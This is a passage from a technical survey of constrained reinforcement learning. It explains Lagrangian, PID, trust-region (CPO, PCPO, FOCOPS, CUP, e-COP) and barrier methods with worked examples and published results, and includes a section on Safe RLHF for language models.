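With gradient steps, the policy changes gradually, but it still oscillates. Treat training in the one-state example as continuous, with the policy moving at a rate a:

dp/dt = a(1 − λ), dλ/dt = η(p − 0.25)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −aη(p − 0.25)

This is the equation of a frictionless spring. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, it oscillates around 0.25 indefinitely, and λ follows a quarter of a cycle behind. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the policy then becomes too cautious.

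Stooke and colleagues found this quarter-cycle lag in the training curves of simulated robots. They recognised it from control engineering, where integral control means correcting a system according to the sum of its past errors, which is exactly what the multiplier update does. Their remedy is a standard PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for its rate of change. With Δ_k = J_c(π_k) − d and I_k the running sum of Δ, cut off at zero, the multiplier becomes

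λ_k = max(0, K_P Δ_k + K_I I_k + K_D max(0, J_c(π_k) − J_c(π_{k−1})))

The proportional term adds friction, −aK_P dp/dt, to the right side of the example's spring equation, so the oscillations die out. The derivative term raises λ while cost is rising, even if the policy is still feasible, and has no effect when cost falls. The integral term is still necessary because λ must be 1 to hold p at 0.25, where the other two terms are zero.

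Damping depends on the policy changing gradually. If every update solved the decision problem exactly, p would still jump between 0 and 1 under any controller.

In experiments with a four-legged robot that had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, proportional control removed most of the oscillation at cost limits from 50 to 200. Stooke and colleagues also summed the violations over all iterates, which gives the cost regret with undiscounted costs. On four tasks, with four runs per setting, proportional control lowered this sum for all but the largest values of K_I. A large K_I alone also suppressed the oscillation, but it made λ swing between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. Derivative control prevented the initial overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. These improvements were observed in experiments, and Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous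 analysis to future work, so PID control doesn't guarantee that any particular iterate is feasible.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by 10, so a controller with the same settings takes longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues compensate by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. With this correction, training runs on one task were nearly identical when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

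PID control still needs tuning. According to the documentation of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later version of the same task suite, too large a K_P makes the multiplier oscillate and too large a K_D makes it overreact to noise. The documentation also says that a high initial λ makes exploration safer but can keep the robot from completing its task. The step size remains a weak point of the plain method. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that an oscillating λ visibly distorted the learning curves, most of all when a network predicted a separate multiplier for each state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates the overall disturbance to the cost and compensates for it. The paper reports less oscillation than with PID, so far only in simulation.

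### Tightening the limit

The guarantee still allows the average cost to exceed the limit slightly, but training with a lower limit can prevent this. In the one-state example with η = 0.4, training with a limit of 0.246 keeps the average cost over 1,000 updates below 0.25 and reduces the average reward by at most 0.004.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, for small problems with unknown transition probabilities. They tighten every constraint by κ, which must be smaller than the slack φ of some strictly feasible policy. The number of samples their method needs to get within ε of the best reward, with no violation, grows as 1/(φ²ε²), compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier model-free method of this kind. For ε = 0.01, that is a million times fewer samples, ignoring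 constants.

Bai and colleagues, however, assume a generative model, which lets the learner pick any state and action and sample the next state. In practice this requires a simulator, whereas the earlier method learns from ordinary episodes. "Zero violation" also applies only to the result of averaging over the run, and individual iterates may exceed the limit. The theorem is therefore useful for training in simulation before deployment, but it doesn't guarantee that a robot learning on the factory floor will stay within the limit.

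### Making the last iterate converge

An engineer who deploys the last iterate needs a proof that the iterates themselves converge to the optimum. Most such proofs change the Lagrangian so that it has a single solution, which removes the ties. Müller and colleagues add two terms with a small weight τ. One is a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The other is τλ²/2, which changes the multiplier update to

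λ_{k+1} = max(0, (1 − ητ)λ_k + η(J_c(π_k) − d))

with a cap on how large λ can become. In the one-state example, the entropy bonus makes the best response vary smoothly with λ instead of jumping from 1 to 0. The factor 1 − ητ makes λ leak away a little at every update, which damps the swings.

The leak also introduces a bias. λ stays constant only when the violation offsets the leak, so the run settles where J_c − d = τλ. With τ = 0.01, the example converges to p ≈ 0.26, slightly above the limit. A smaller τ reduces the excess but weakens the damping, and training takes longer. Müller and colleagues prove that, for any number of constraints, the last iterate comes within ε of both the best reward and the limits. However, the number of updates grows as 1/ε¹⁰.

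"Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs" proves the first bound on cost regret for an efficient primal-dual method when transition probabilities are unknown, answering a question that Efroni and colleagues had left open. The bound grows as K^0.93 over K episodes, so halving the bound on the average excess takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times under the square-root bound for linear-programming methods.

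The regularised method seems to work better in practice than the theory suggests. On a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, the ordinary primal-dual method kept violating its constraint throughout the run, while the regularised version's oscillations died out. Müller and colleagues had to choose τ and η by experiment, because with the theorem's values the benefit takes very many episodes to appear.

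*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) analyses a similar regularised method and also an optimistic one, whose error shrinks by a constant factor per update. An optimistic step extrapolates from the last two gradients. In its usual form, it changes λ by η(2Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}), which equals ηΔ_k + η(Δ_k − Δ_{k−1}). This is integral plus proportional control with K_P = K_I = η, much the same correction that Stooke and colleagues reached through engineering. The 2023 analysis assumes a known model. According to *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025), it also covers only one constraint and gives rates that depend on the number of states and actions.

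Montenegro and colleagues extend last-iterate convergence to continuous states and actions with several constraints. They regularise only the multiplier, with a weight ω. Solving for λ then leaves a quadratic penalty, and the policy maximises

J_r(π) − (1/2ω) max(0, J_c(π) − d)²

In the one-state example, the maximum is at p = 0.25 + ω, so this method too ends slightly above the limit unless the engineer lowers d. The proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy with a small gradient is close to the global optimum. This assumption is hard to verify for a neural network. The paper also shows when an engineer can switch off the policy's randomness after training. A robot that can only choose "fast" or "slow" would then either earn no reward or incur four times the permitted cost, but one with a continuous speed setting can run at a quarter of full speed.

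The augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that Lu and colleagues adapt to CMDPs, avoids the bias by adding a quadratic penalty of weight β while still updating the multiplier. At a given λ, the one-state policy maximises p − (β/2) max(0, p − 0.25 + λ/β)², which gives p = 0.25 + (1 − λ)/β. The multiplier then rises by β/2 times the violation, which halves its distance from λ* = 1 and so halves the next violation. Starting from λ = 0.05 with β = 4, the first three values of p are 0.488, 0.369 and 0.309. Every iterate violates the limit, but the cost regret never exceeds 0.475, compared with 190 and rising for the plain method. Starting with λ above 1 would keep the policy within the limit, with p approaching 0.25 from below, but in a real problem the engineer doesn't know λ* in advance.

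Each of these updates requires solving a harder policy problem than the ordinary Lagrangian does, because the penalty isn't a sum of per-step rewards. Lu and colleagues prove that the last iterate is within ε of optimal after on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy-gradient evaluations. Their proof covers small problems and log-linear policies, in which the log-probabilities are weighted sums of given features, up to a normalising constant. For neural networks they rely on experiments, in which the method performed about as well as established, heavily tuned methods.

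### Safe RLHF: a constraint on language models

Lagrangian methods have also been used to fine-tune language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them, with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. The language model maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost.

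In CMDP terms, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and both scores arrive with the last token. Ordinary RLHF also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Safe RLHF* assigns half of this penalty to the reward and half to the cost. Because the training objective is divided by 1 + λ, this split keeps the penalty's weight the same for any value of λ.

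The multiplier update uses a moving average of the cost model's scores. This reduces noise but delays the response to a change in cost, and delay tends to make oscillation worse. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update in logarithmic form:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α λ_k J_C(π_k)

Here α is the step size, and a positive J_C means that the average cost is above the limit. The logarithm keeps λ positive without a cut-off at zero, but it makes the percentage change in each update depend on λ. With α = 0.1 and J_C = 1, a multiplier of 5 grows by 65% in one update and a multiplier of 0.1 by only 1%. A long period with costs below the limit can therefore leave λ so small that it grows slowly when harmful responses return.

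If the cost model gives low scores to some type of harmful response, the language model can produce it freely and still satisfy the constraint, and training for reward will favour such responses if they also seem helpful. A separate problem is that the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so many harmless answers can offset a few dangerous ones, as in the earlier example of the robot arm that is wrecked in one episode out of ten.

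Several later methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of them. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence instead of just in expectation. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the averaging problem more directly. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning on the preference data, so it has no alternating updates that could oscillate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the constrained formulation but uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its response.

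## Trust-region methods: limiting each update so that the cost stays in bounds

Trust-region methods predict the cost of a new policy before running it and choose each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. They also keep the new policy close to the current one, where the prediction is most reliable. A Lagrangian method, by contrast, raises the multiplier only after a batch of data shows that the policy exceeds the limit. The first of these trust-region methods was constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017. CPO has a bound on how far any iterate can exceed the limit, but at common settings this bound is larger than the highest possible cost of any policy.

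### Predicting the cost of a policy from old data

After each batch, the learner has data only from the current policy π. It could run a candidate π′ to check whether it is feasible, but a dangerous candidate would do damage during the check. The learner could instead estimate the cost of π′ from the recorded episodes, weighting each by how much more likely it is under π′ than under π. This weight is the product of the ratios π′(a | s)/π(a | s) over all steps in the episode. If π′ makes each of 500 recorded actions 5% more likely, the weight is nearly 40 billion, so a handful of episodes can dominate the estimate.

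CPO avoids these products by using advantages. Let x_π(s) be the discounted share of time that π spends in state s. An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 gives the exact difference in cost between two policies:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_c(s, a)], with s drawn from x_π′ and a from π′

Here A_c is the cost advantage under the old policy π. The identity averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the new policy visits, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) turns this average into a discounted total. The learner can't use it directly, because it doesn't know which states the new policy will visit. The surrogate S_c replaces them with the states in the data:

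S_c(π′) = J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_c(s, a)], with s drawn from x_π and a from π′

Estimating the surrogate requires only one ratio per step instead of a product over the whole episode.

In the one-state example, the surrogate is exact because the policy can't change which states the learner visits. A new policy with probability p′ has an average cost advantage of p′(1 − p) − (1 − p′)p = p′ − p, which is the true change in cost per step.

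With exact advantages, any error in the surrogate must therefore come from a change in the visited states. Suppose a warehouse robot first chooses whether to enter a narrow aisle and, once inside, whether to drive fast. Driving fast there has a cost of 1. If the robot chooses each with probability 0.5, the expected cost is 0.25. An update then raises both probabilities to 0.6. The surrogate adds 0.05 for entering more often and 0.05 for driving fast more often, which gives 0.35, but the true cost is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The surrogate leaves out 0.01, the product of the two changes, because it counts the increase in fast driving only at the old rate of visits to the aisle. If one probability had risen and the other had fallen, the surrogate would have been too high.

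Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on this error:

J_c(π′) ≤ S_c(π′) + 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[D_TV(s)], with s drawn from x_π

D_TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies in state s, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps on which cost builds up, and the other reflects the number of earlier steps at which a different action could have led to a different state.

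The proof bounds the surrogate's error by the change in visited states, then bounds that change by D_TV. The second step must hold even in the worst possible environment, which makes the bound loose. In the one-state example, the true error is always zero, but at γ = 0.99 a step from p = 0.20 to p = 0.25 adds a margin of 49.5 to a discounted total that can never exceed 100.

### An update that provably stays feasible

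Trust-region methods usually measure the change in a policy by its KL divergence, which in state s is

D_KL(s) = Σ_a π′(a | s) ln( π′(a | s) / π(a | s) )

It is zero if the two policies are the same, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees that D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2). Let K(π′) be the average of D_KL over the states in the data. The idealised update is then

maximise E[A_r(s, a)] − α√K(π′), subject to S_c(π′) + β√K(π′) ≤ d

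with β = √2 · γε/(1 − γ)² and a matching coefficient α for the reward. The left side of the constraint is the upper bound on cost that keeps every iterate feasible after a feasible start. The penalty in the objective guarantees in the same way that the reward return never falls.

This guarantee requires very small steps. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, β is 1,400. Suppose a policy has slack of 5 and moves in a direction that leaves the surrogate cost unchanged. It can then go only as far as K = (5/1,400)², or about 0.000013, roughly 1/800 of the 0.01 that Achiam and colleagues allow in their experiments. The penalty on the reward side shortens the step further.

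### The update CPO uses

CPO drops both penalties and puts a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence:

maximise E[A_r(s, a)], subject to S_c(π′) ≤ d and K(π′) ≤ δ

The trust region is the set of policies π′ with K(π′) ≤ δ. Without the cost constraint, the update is the one used in trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard method for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Solving the problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO approximates it near the current parameters θ_k. Let y = θ − θ_k be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and m the slack. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at y = 0, so its first non-zero term is quadratic, with a matrix H called the Fisher information matrix. The approximate problem is

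maximise gᵀy, subject to bᵀy ≤ m and ½ yᵀHy ≤ δ

The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit cuts it with a flat plane. The best step has the form

y = (1/ρ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

where λ is the multiplier on cost and ρ is the multiplier on the trust region. With a single cost, both have explicit formulas in terms of three numbers, u = gᵀH⁻¹g, v = gᵀH⁻¹b and w = bᵀH⁻¹b. CPO first considers the TRPO step, √(2δ/u) H⁻¹g. If that step satisfies the cost limit, λ is zero and CPO takes it. Otherwise both limits usually bind, and

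ρ = √( (u − v²/w) / (2δ − m²/w) ), λ = (v − ρm)/w

When there is no slack, λ = v/w, and subtracting λb removes exactly the part of the reward direction that would raise the cost. CPO calculates λ afresh at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, so the multiplier can lag behind a change in the policy. If the current policy is so far above the limit that the plane does not intersect the trust region, the problem has no solution, and CPO takes a recovery step chosen only to lower the cost.

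The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter. The network for the humanoid robot in the 2017 experiments has about 9,000 parameters, so H has about 81 million entries, and inverting it at every update would be slow. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by multiplying H by a series of vectors, without storing or inverting H.

The proposed step may still violate the original constraints because it is based on a linear approximation of the curved cost surrogate. CPO therefore finishes with a backtracking line search, which evaluates the cost surrogate and the KL divergence at the proposed parameters and shortens the step by a constant factor until both are within their limits.

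If p itself is the parameter in the one-state example, the quadratic KL limit allows each update to change it by up to √(2δp(1 − p)). With δ = 0.01 and a start at p = 0.10, the next four iterates are 0.142, 0.192, 0.248 and 0.25. The policy then stays at 0.25, which is optimal, whereas dual descent on the same problem never settled. No iterate violates the cost limit. The cost multiplier is 0 for the first three updates and 1, its correct value, on the fourth.

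### What the guarantee is worth

Because the practical update limits S_c to d and K to δ, the bound gives a worst case for the cost return of the next iterate:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing. An ε of 0.1 is not pessimistic, because a single state can produce it if the new policy is one percentage point more likely there to choose an action that adds 10 to the expected cost. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments. With the same ε and δ, that makes the second term 563, while the highest possible discounted cost is 200.

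The bound is more useful for short horizons. At γ = 0.9, the margin is about 1.3 and the highest possible cost is 10. Engineers can also use the bound to see how the risk scales, since halving 1 − γ roughly quadruples the margin. Reducing δ shrinks the margin directly and usually also lowers ε, because the average advantage in every state is zero under the old policy and a smaller policy change tends to keep it closer to zero. Getting the margin down from 140 to 1 requires a δ about 20,000 times smaller if ε stays the same, but only 140 times smaller if ε shrinks in proportion to √δ. The actual reduction needed depends on the state with the largest change, and the trust region limits only the average change over states.

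At typical settings, therefore, the formula is not evidence that a particular CPO run was safe. Showing this requires measuring the costs of the policies produced during the run.

### Where practice departs from the theory

The worst-case formula assumes exact advantages and an exact solution to the update problem. The one-state example has no error from changes in the visited states, so it isolates the effects of the other approximations.

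Linearisation error is the easiest to correct. A network typically outputs a score θ and converts it to a probability, for example with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Starting from p = 0.20, the linearised constraint allows θ to rise by 0.3125 and predicts a new p of exactly 0.25. The true value is 0.255 because the curve bends upwards. The line search catches this error because it evaluates the surrogate itself. Scaling the step by 0.8 gives p = 0.243, which is feasible. The line search can also catch errors from the conjugate gradient method, as long as they show up in the surrogate or the KL divergence.

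Sampling error is harder to deal with, because the line search uses the same batch as the update and so can't detect an unlucky one. If p is 0.25 and the learner estimates the cost from 1,000 independent steps, the standard error is about 0.014. When a batch gives an estimate of 0.236, the apparent slack is 0.014, and CPO raises p to 0.264. In complex tasks the steps within an episode aren't independent, so the number of episodes matters more than the number of steps. The humanoid's batches had 50,000 steps, equal to 50 full-length episodes of 1,000 steps each.

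CPO also has to estimate advantages. It uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which blends observed costs with the predictions of a value network. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the blend, with higher values giving more weight to costs far in the future. For the four-legged robot and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to keep this setting below 1 for cost advantages, because at 1 they substantially overestimated the size of the cost gradient and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked almost as well.

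All of these errors matter more because the constraint acts only at the boundary. As long as a full TRPO step stays within the limit, λ is zero and cost has no effect on the update. CPO then moves up to the limit and stays there, where any underestimate of the cost produces a violation. In the one-state example with batches of 1,000 steps and exact advantages, about half of CPO's iterates exceed the limit once it has been reached. The excesses are small, adding up to a cost regret of about 5.5 over 1,000 updates, compared with 190 for dual descent without noise, but they continue because each batch brings new noise. Cost shaping leaves some room for these errors, and C-TRPO, a later method, changes the trust region so that steps shrink near the limit.

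### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks with three robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay mostly within a narrower strip. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained every combination except the humanoid on Gather. They used five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots. The cost limits in Circle were 5 for the point mass and 10 for the ant and humanoid.

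Experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with TRPO, which ignores the cost, and with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region steps as CPO but adjusted its multiplier by the usual gradient rule. TRPO broke the limit in every task, confirming that reward and cost conflict in these tasks. CPO approximately enforced the constraint in all five combinations of agent and task, and with the point mass its cost settled almost exactly at the limit. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit, but its cost rose above the limit or fell well below it during training.

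The primal-dual method failed most clearly in Ant-Circle, where the cost spiked when the ant learned to run. At each update, the multiplier rose by the violation times a learning rate of 0.01, so with an excess of 10 it would need ten updates to rise by 1. A higher rate would have shortened the spike, but Achiam and colleagues point out that too high a rate makes the method overcorrect. They tried rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which worked better.

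One possible remedy is to start with a high multiplier. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 in the two point-mass tasks, which kept the policy feasible but could substantially reduce the reward. A multiplier that high falls slowly. In Point-Circle the slack can't exceed 5, so the multiplier falls by at most 0.05 per update and needs at least 20,000 updates to reach zero. In Point-Gather, where the limit is 0.1, it would need at least a million. Because the test used such an extreme starting value, it doesn't show how a moderate one would do. Achiam and colleagues argue that no starting value is enough in general, because the multiplier can fall while the robot is cautious and then be too low when the robot learns a new behaviour, as in Ant-Circle.

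They also trained with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced policies that maximised reward but incurred very high cost, while a penalty of 5 produced policies that avoided cost but never learned to earn reward. An engineer would have to find a workable value between 1 and 5, and would only know whether it worked after a full training run.

These results support the main claim for CPO, that it holds cost near the limit more consistently than a plain primal-dual method. They are weaker evidence that each policy produced during training stays within the limit, because the curves show averages over seeds, and some seeds can exceed the limit even when the average meets it.

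### Separating the reward step from the cost limit

CPO considers reward and cost together, so its problem has no solution when the policy is too far above the limit. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update in two. Their method, PCPO, first takes a plain TRPO step. If the resulting policy breaks the linearised cost limit, PCPO moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the limit. In the notation above, the whole update is

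y = √(2δ/u) H⁻¹g − max( 0, (√(2δ/u) v − m) / (bᵀL⁻¹b) ) L⁻¹b

The matrix L defines "nearest" by KL divergence when L = H, and by Euclidean distance between parameters when L = I, the identity matrix. PCPO needs no line search, but it still needs conjugate gradients for H⁻¹.

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on a later constrained method, describes this as a simpler update that enforces the constraints only after the reward step. The delay does no harm in itself, because the learner never runs the intermediate policy.

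When a policy is exactly at its cost limit, PCPO with the KL projection moves in the same direction as CPO but less far. CPO extends the step to the edge of the trust region, while PCPO keeps only the part of the TRPO step that remains after projection. If the reward and cost gradients have a correlation of 0.9 (v/√(uw) = 0.9), PCPO's step is 44% as long as CPO's. The smaller steps may partly explain PCPO's better record on constraint violations.

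CPO and PCPO differ more when the policy is infeasible. At p = 0.40 in the one-state example with δ = 0.01, CPO can't reach the limit within the trust region, and its recovery step takes p to about 0.33. PCPO first raises p to 0.47 and then projects it to 0.25. This works here because the surrogate is exact, but the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is about 0.05, five times δ. In a task where the visited states can change, the surrogate is less reliable at that distance. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound for PCPO as for CPO when the starting policy is feasible, and a looser bound that grows with the current violation when it is infeasible.

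"Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization" tested PCPO on Circle, Gather and two traffic tasks, with five runs each. In one traffic task, the learner controls traffic lights, and no light should stay red for more than seven seconds in a row. In the other, it steers autonomous vehicles through a merge without holding up human drivers for too long. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. With the point mass, it reached the same reward as CPO with 66 times less cumulative violation in Circle and 15 times less in Gather. The parameter-distance version of PCPO kept to the limit more closely, but its reward fluctuated more. All methods used δ = 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than in the 2017 experiments, so the comparison doesn't show how PCPO behaves with larger steps.

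### Replacing the matrix with gradient steps

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace CPO's errors to sampling, Taylor approximation and the conjugate gradient method. Their method, FOCOPS, avoids the last two by solving the update problem over all possible policies before considering the network. In that larger space the problem is convex, and if the current policy is feasible, the solution has a simple form:

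π*(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / ρ )

Actions become more likely if their reward advantage exceeds λ times their cost advantage, and ρ controls how strong this effect is. The network usually can't represent π* exactly, so FOCOPS trains it to match π* as closely as possible in KL divergence, using ordinary gradient steps on small batches. FOCOPS skips states where the policy has already changed by more than δ and stops once the average change exceeds δ.

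The policy π* satisfies CPO's worst-case bound if λ and ρ have their optimal values, but calculating those values takes too much computation for a large problem. FOCOPS instead keeps ρ fixed, at 1.5 in the best setting, and adjusts λ with the same rule as a Lagrangian method. This brings back the lag that CPO had removed. If λ is still zero when the one-state policy reaches p = 0.25, only the KL limit restricts the next update, and with δ = 0.01 it allows p to rise to about 0.31. The bound on π* doesn't cover this step, because λ is not at its optimal value.

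Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report good results over ten seeds. FOCOPS earned the most reward in five of six tasks in which a robot has to walk without exceeding a speed limit. It also earned the most in two versions of Circle. In the ant version, it earned 966 compared with 391 for CPO, at almost the same cost. However, its final average cost was slightly above the limit in two of the six speed tasks, by 0.2% and 3%, while CPO's was below the limit in all six.

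Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, combine gradient steps with a projection. Their method, CUP, first improves the reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence instead of a fixed trust region. It then looks for the closest policy that satisfies

S_c(π′) + β√K(π′) ≤ d

This is the constraint from the idealised CPO update, which leaves a larger margin when the step is larger. CUP makes β tunable so that steps need not be tiny, but a β below its theoretical value no longer guarantees feasibility. CUP solves the projection by taking gradient steps on the policy and on a Lagrange multiplier.

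CUP extends CPO's bound, which assumes ordinary advantages, to surrogates that use GAE, as most implementations do. CPO's bound is the special case where the GAE parameter is 0. For other values, CUP's bound depends on the number of states. With γ = 0.99, a GAE parameter of 0.95 and 10,000 states, the coefficient on the policy change is about 470 times larger than CPO's, and for a robot with continuous states it has no finite value. The theorem shows that GAE fits into the same framework, but it gives no usable limit on violations in the tasks CUP was designed for.

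### A penalty that starts before the limit

Discounted methods assume that the best policy depends only on the state. In an episode of fixed length it can also depend on the time, since a robot with two steps left has no reason to begin a detour that pays off after ten. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, adapt the trust-region approach to such tasks. They replace Kakade and Langford's identity with a version for H steps, in which the difference between two policies is the sum over steps of the new policy's average advantage at that step:

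J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = Σ_{h=1}^{H} E[A_{c,h}(s_h, a_h)], with s_h and a_h drawn from π′

The costs are undiscounted, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. The states that the new policy will visit at each step are still unknown, so e-COP again substitutes the states from the previous batch. It keeps the policy from changing too much without using the Fisher matrix, by clipping the ratio π′(a | s)/π(a | s) to a narrow range around 1, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method for ordinary reinforcement learning.

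The other change concerns behaviour near the limit. In e-COP, the cost enters the objective through a quadratic penalty of the same form as in the augmented Lagrangian:

(β/2) · max(0, S_c(π′) − d + λ/β)²

The penalty starts once the predicted cost is within λ/β of the limit. In the one-state example, with λ = 0.2 and β = 4, it starts at p = 0.20, so the policy slows down before it reaches 0.25. If λ starts at zero, however, the penalty does not start early the first time the policy approaches the limit, because λ rises only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit.

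Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if β and λ are large enough. Their theorem doesn't give the required values, so e-COP raises β during training, up to a maximum. Unlike CPO's result, the theorem also doesn't bound the violation after each update.

In eight tasks with five runs each, e-COP was the only method whose final average cost was below every limit in every task, although another constrained method sometimes earned more reward. CPO earned more in three of the tasks but exceeded the limit in all three, once with a cost of 35.1 against a limit of 25. Many of the confidence intervals are too wide to establish whether the average cost is below the limit. In a traffic-light task with a limit of 75, for instance, e-COP had a cost of 71.3 ± 26.9.

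### The same method in two papers

Zhang and colleagues and Yang, Ji and colleagues both ran CPO on the same four simulated robots, with almost the same cost limits and ten seeds. Their results for it are very different:

| Robot (cost limit) | CPO reward and cost, Zhang and colleagues | CPO reward and cost, Yang, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,406 and 100 | 1,030 and 121 |
| Hopper (83) | 1,167 and 80 | 876 and 77 |
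| Swimmer (24.5) | 20 and 24 | 19 and 42 |
| Humanoid (20) | 3,953 and 16 | 327 and 26 |

CPO stays within all four limits in the first paper and breaks three of them in the second. Its reward on the humanoid differs twelvefold between the two papers, and FOCOPS shows a similarly large gap, with 4,530 in its own paper and 543 in the CUP paper. Differences in training length, tuning and code could all contribute. Within each paper, the new method beats CPO on the humanoid by much less, about 15% for FOCOPS and a factor of three for CUP. Running these updates in the same code on the intended task is therefore a safer way to choose between them than relying on a published ranking.

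## Barrier and penalty methods: smaller steps near the limit

CPO takes full-sized steps until it reaches the limit, whereas barrier methods take smaller steps as the policy's cost approaches it. Putting the barrier in the objective changes which policy scores best, so training settles below the limit. Putting it in the trust region avoids this bias, because the trust region affects only how far each update can move the policy. Exact penalties have no effect until the policy crosses the limit, or a line just inside it. They are simpler and let training start from a policy that already exceeds the limit, but they allow violations.

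### A barrier in the objective

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, took the logarithmic barrier from interior-point methods, a classical family of algorithms for constrained optimisation. Their method, interior-point policy optimization (IPO), maximises

J_r(π) + η ln(d − J_c(π))

Here η is the strength of the barrier, whereas in the section on Lagrangian methods it is the step size of a multiplier. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the slack approaches zero, so the best policy under this objective is always strictly feasible. In practice, IPO replaces J_r with PPO's clipped surrogate and improves the whole objective by gradient steps.

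In the one-state example, the objective is p + η ln(0.25 − p). Its slope is 1 − η/(0.25 − p), which is zero at p = 0.25 − η. With η = 0.05, training stops at p = 0.20, where the reward is a fifth less than the limit allows.

In the slope, the factor η/(0.25 − p) replaces the Lagrange multiplier as the weight on cost, and it rises automatically as the slack, 0.25 − p, shrinks. Training stops where this weight equals the reward gained per unit of cost, so the remaining slack is η divided by that rate. Multiplying all rewards by 10 therefore cuts the remaining slack to a tenth, so a value of η that suits one task may be far too large or too small for another.

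Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier reduces the best achievable reward by at most η times the number of constraints. In the one-state example the loss is exactly η, so no tighter bound holds in general. The proof assumes that any point with zero gradient is the global optimum. This is correct for concave problems, but a neural network can have zero-gradient points that are not the global optimum.

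Lowering η reduces the bias but makes the objective harder to optimise. In the example, the objective's slope near the maximum changes by 1/η per unit of p, so gradient ascent is unstable if its step size exceeds 2η. This limit is 0.1 at η = 0.05 but only 0.04 at η = 0.02. Liu and colleagues observed the same trade-off in experiments, where a weaker barrier led to higher reward and cost but slower convergence. They suggest a binary search for the best value.

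The barrier doesn't stop a large gradient step from crossing the cost limit. At p = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the slope is 0.75, and a step size of 0.3 takes the policy to 0.275, where the logarithm is undefined. The logarithm is also undefined if the starting policy is infeasible, so IPO needs a feasible start.

In three simulated robot tasks with ten seeds each, IPO ended with more reward and less cost than CPO on average, although CPO converged faster. This is consistent with the bias because the bias is measured against the best feasible policy, which CPO evidently hadn't found. A Lagrangian method matched IPO in one of the tasks, Point-Gather, after a search over its initial multiplier and learning rate, but it had larger swings during training. In Point-Circle, it did worst of the constrained methods.

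### A barrier in the trust region

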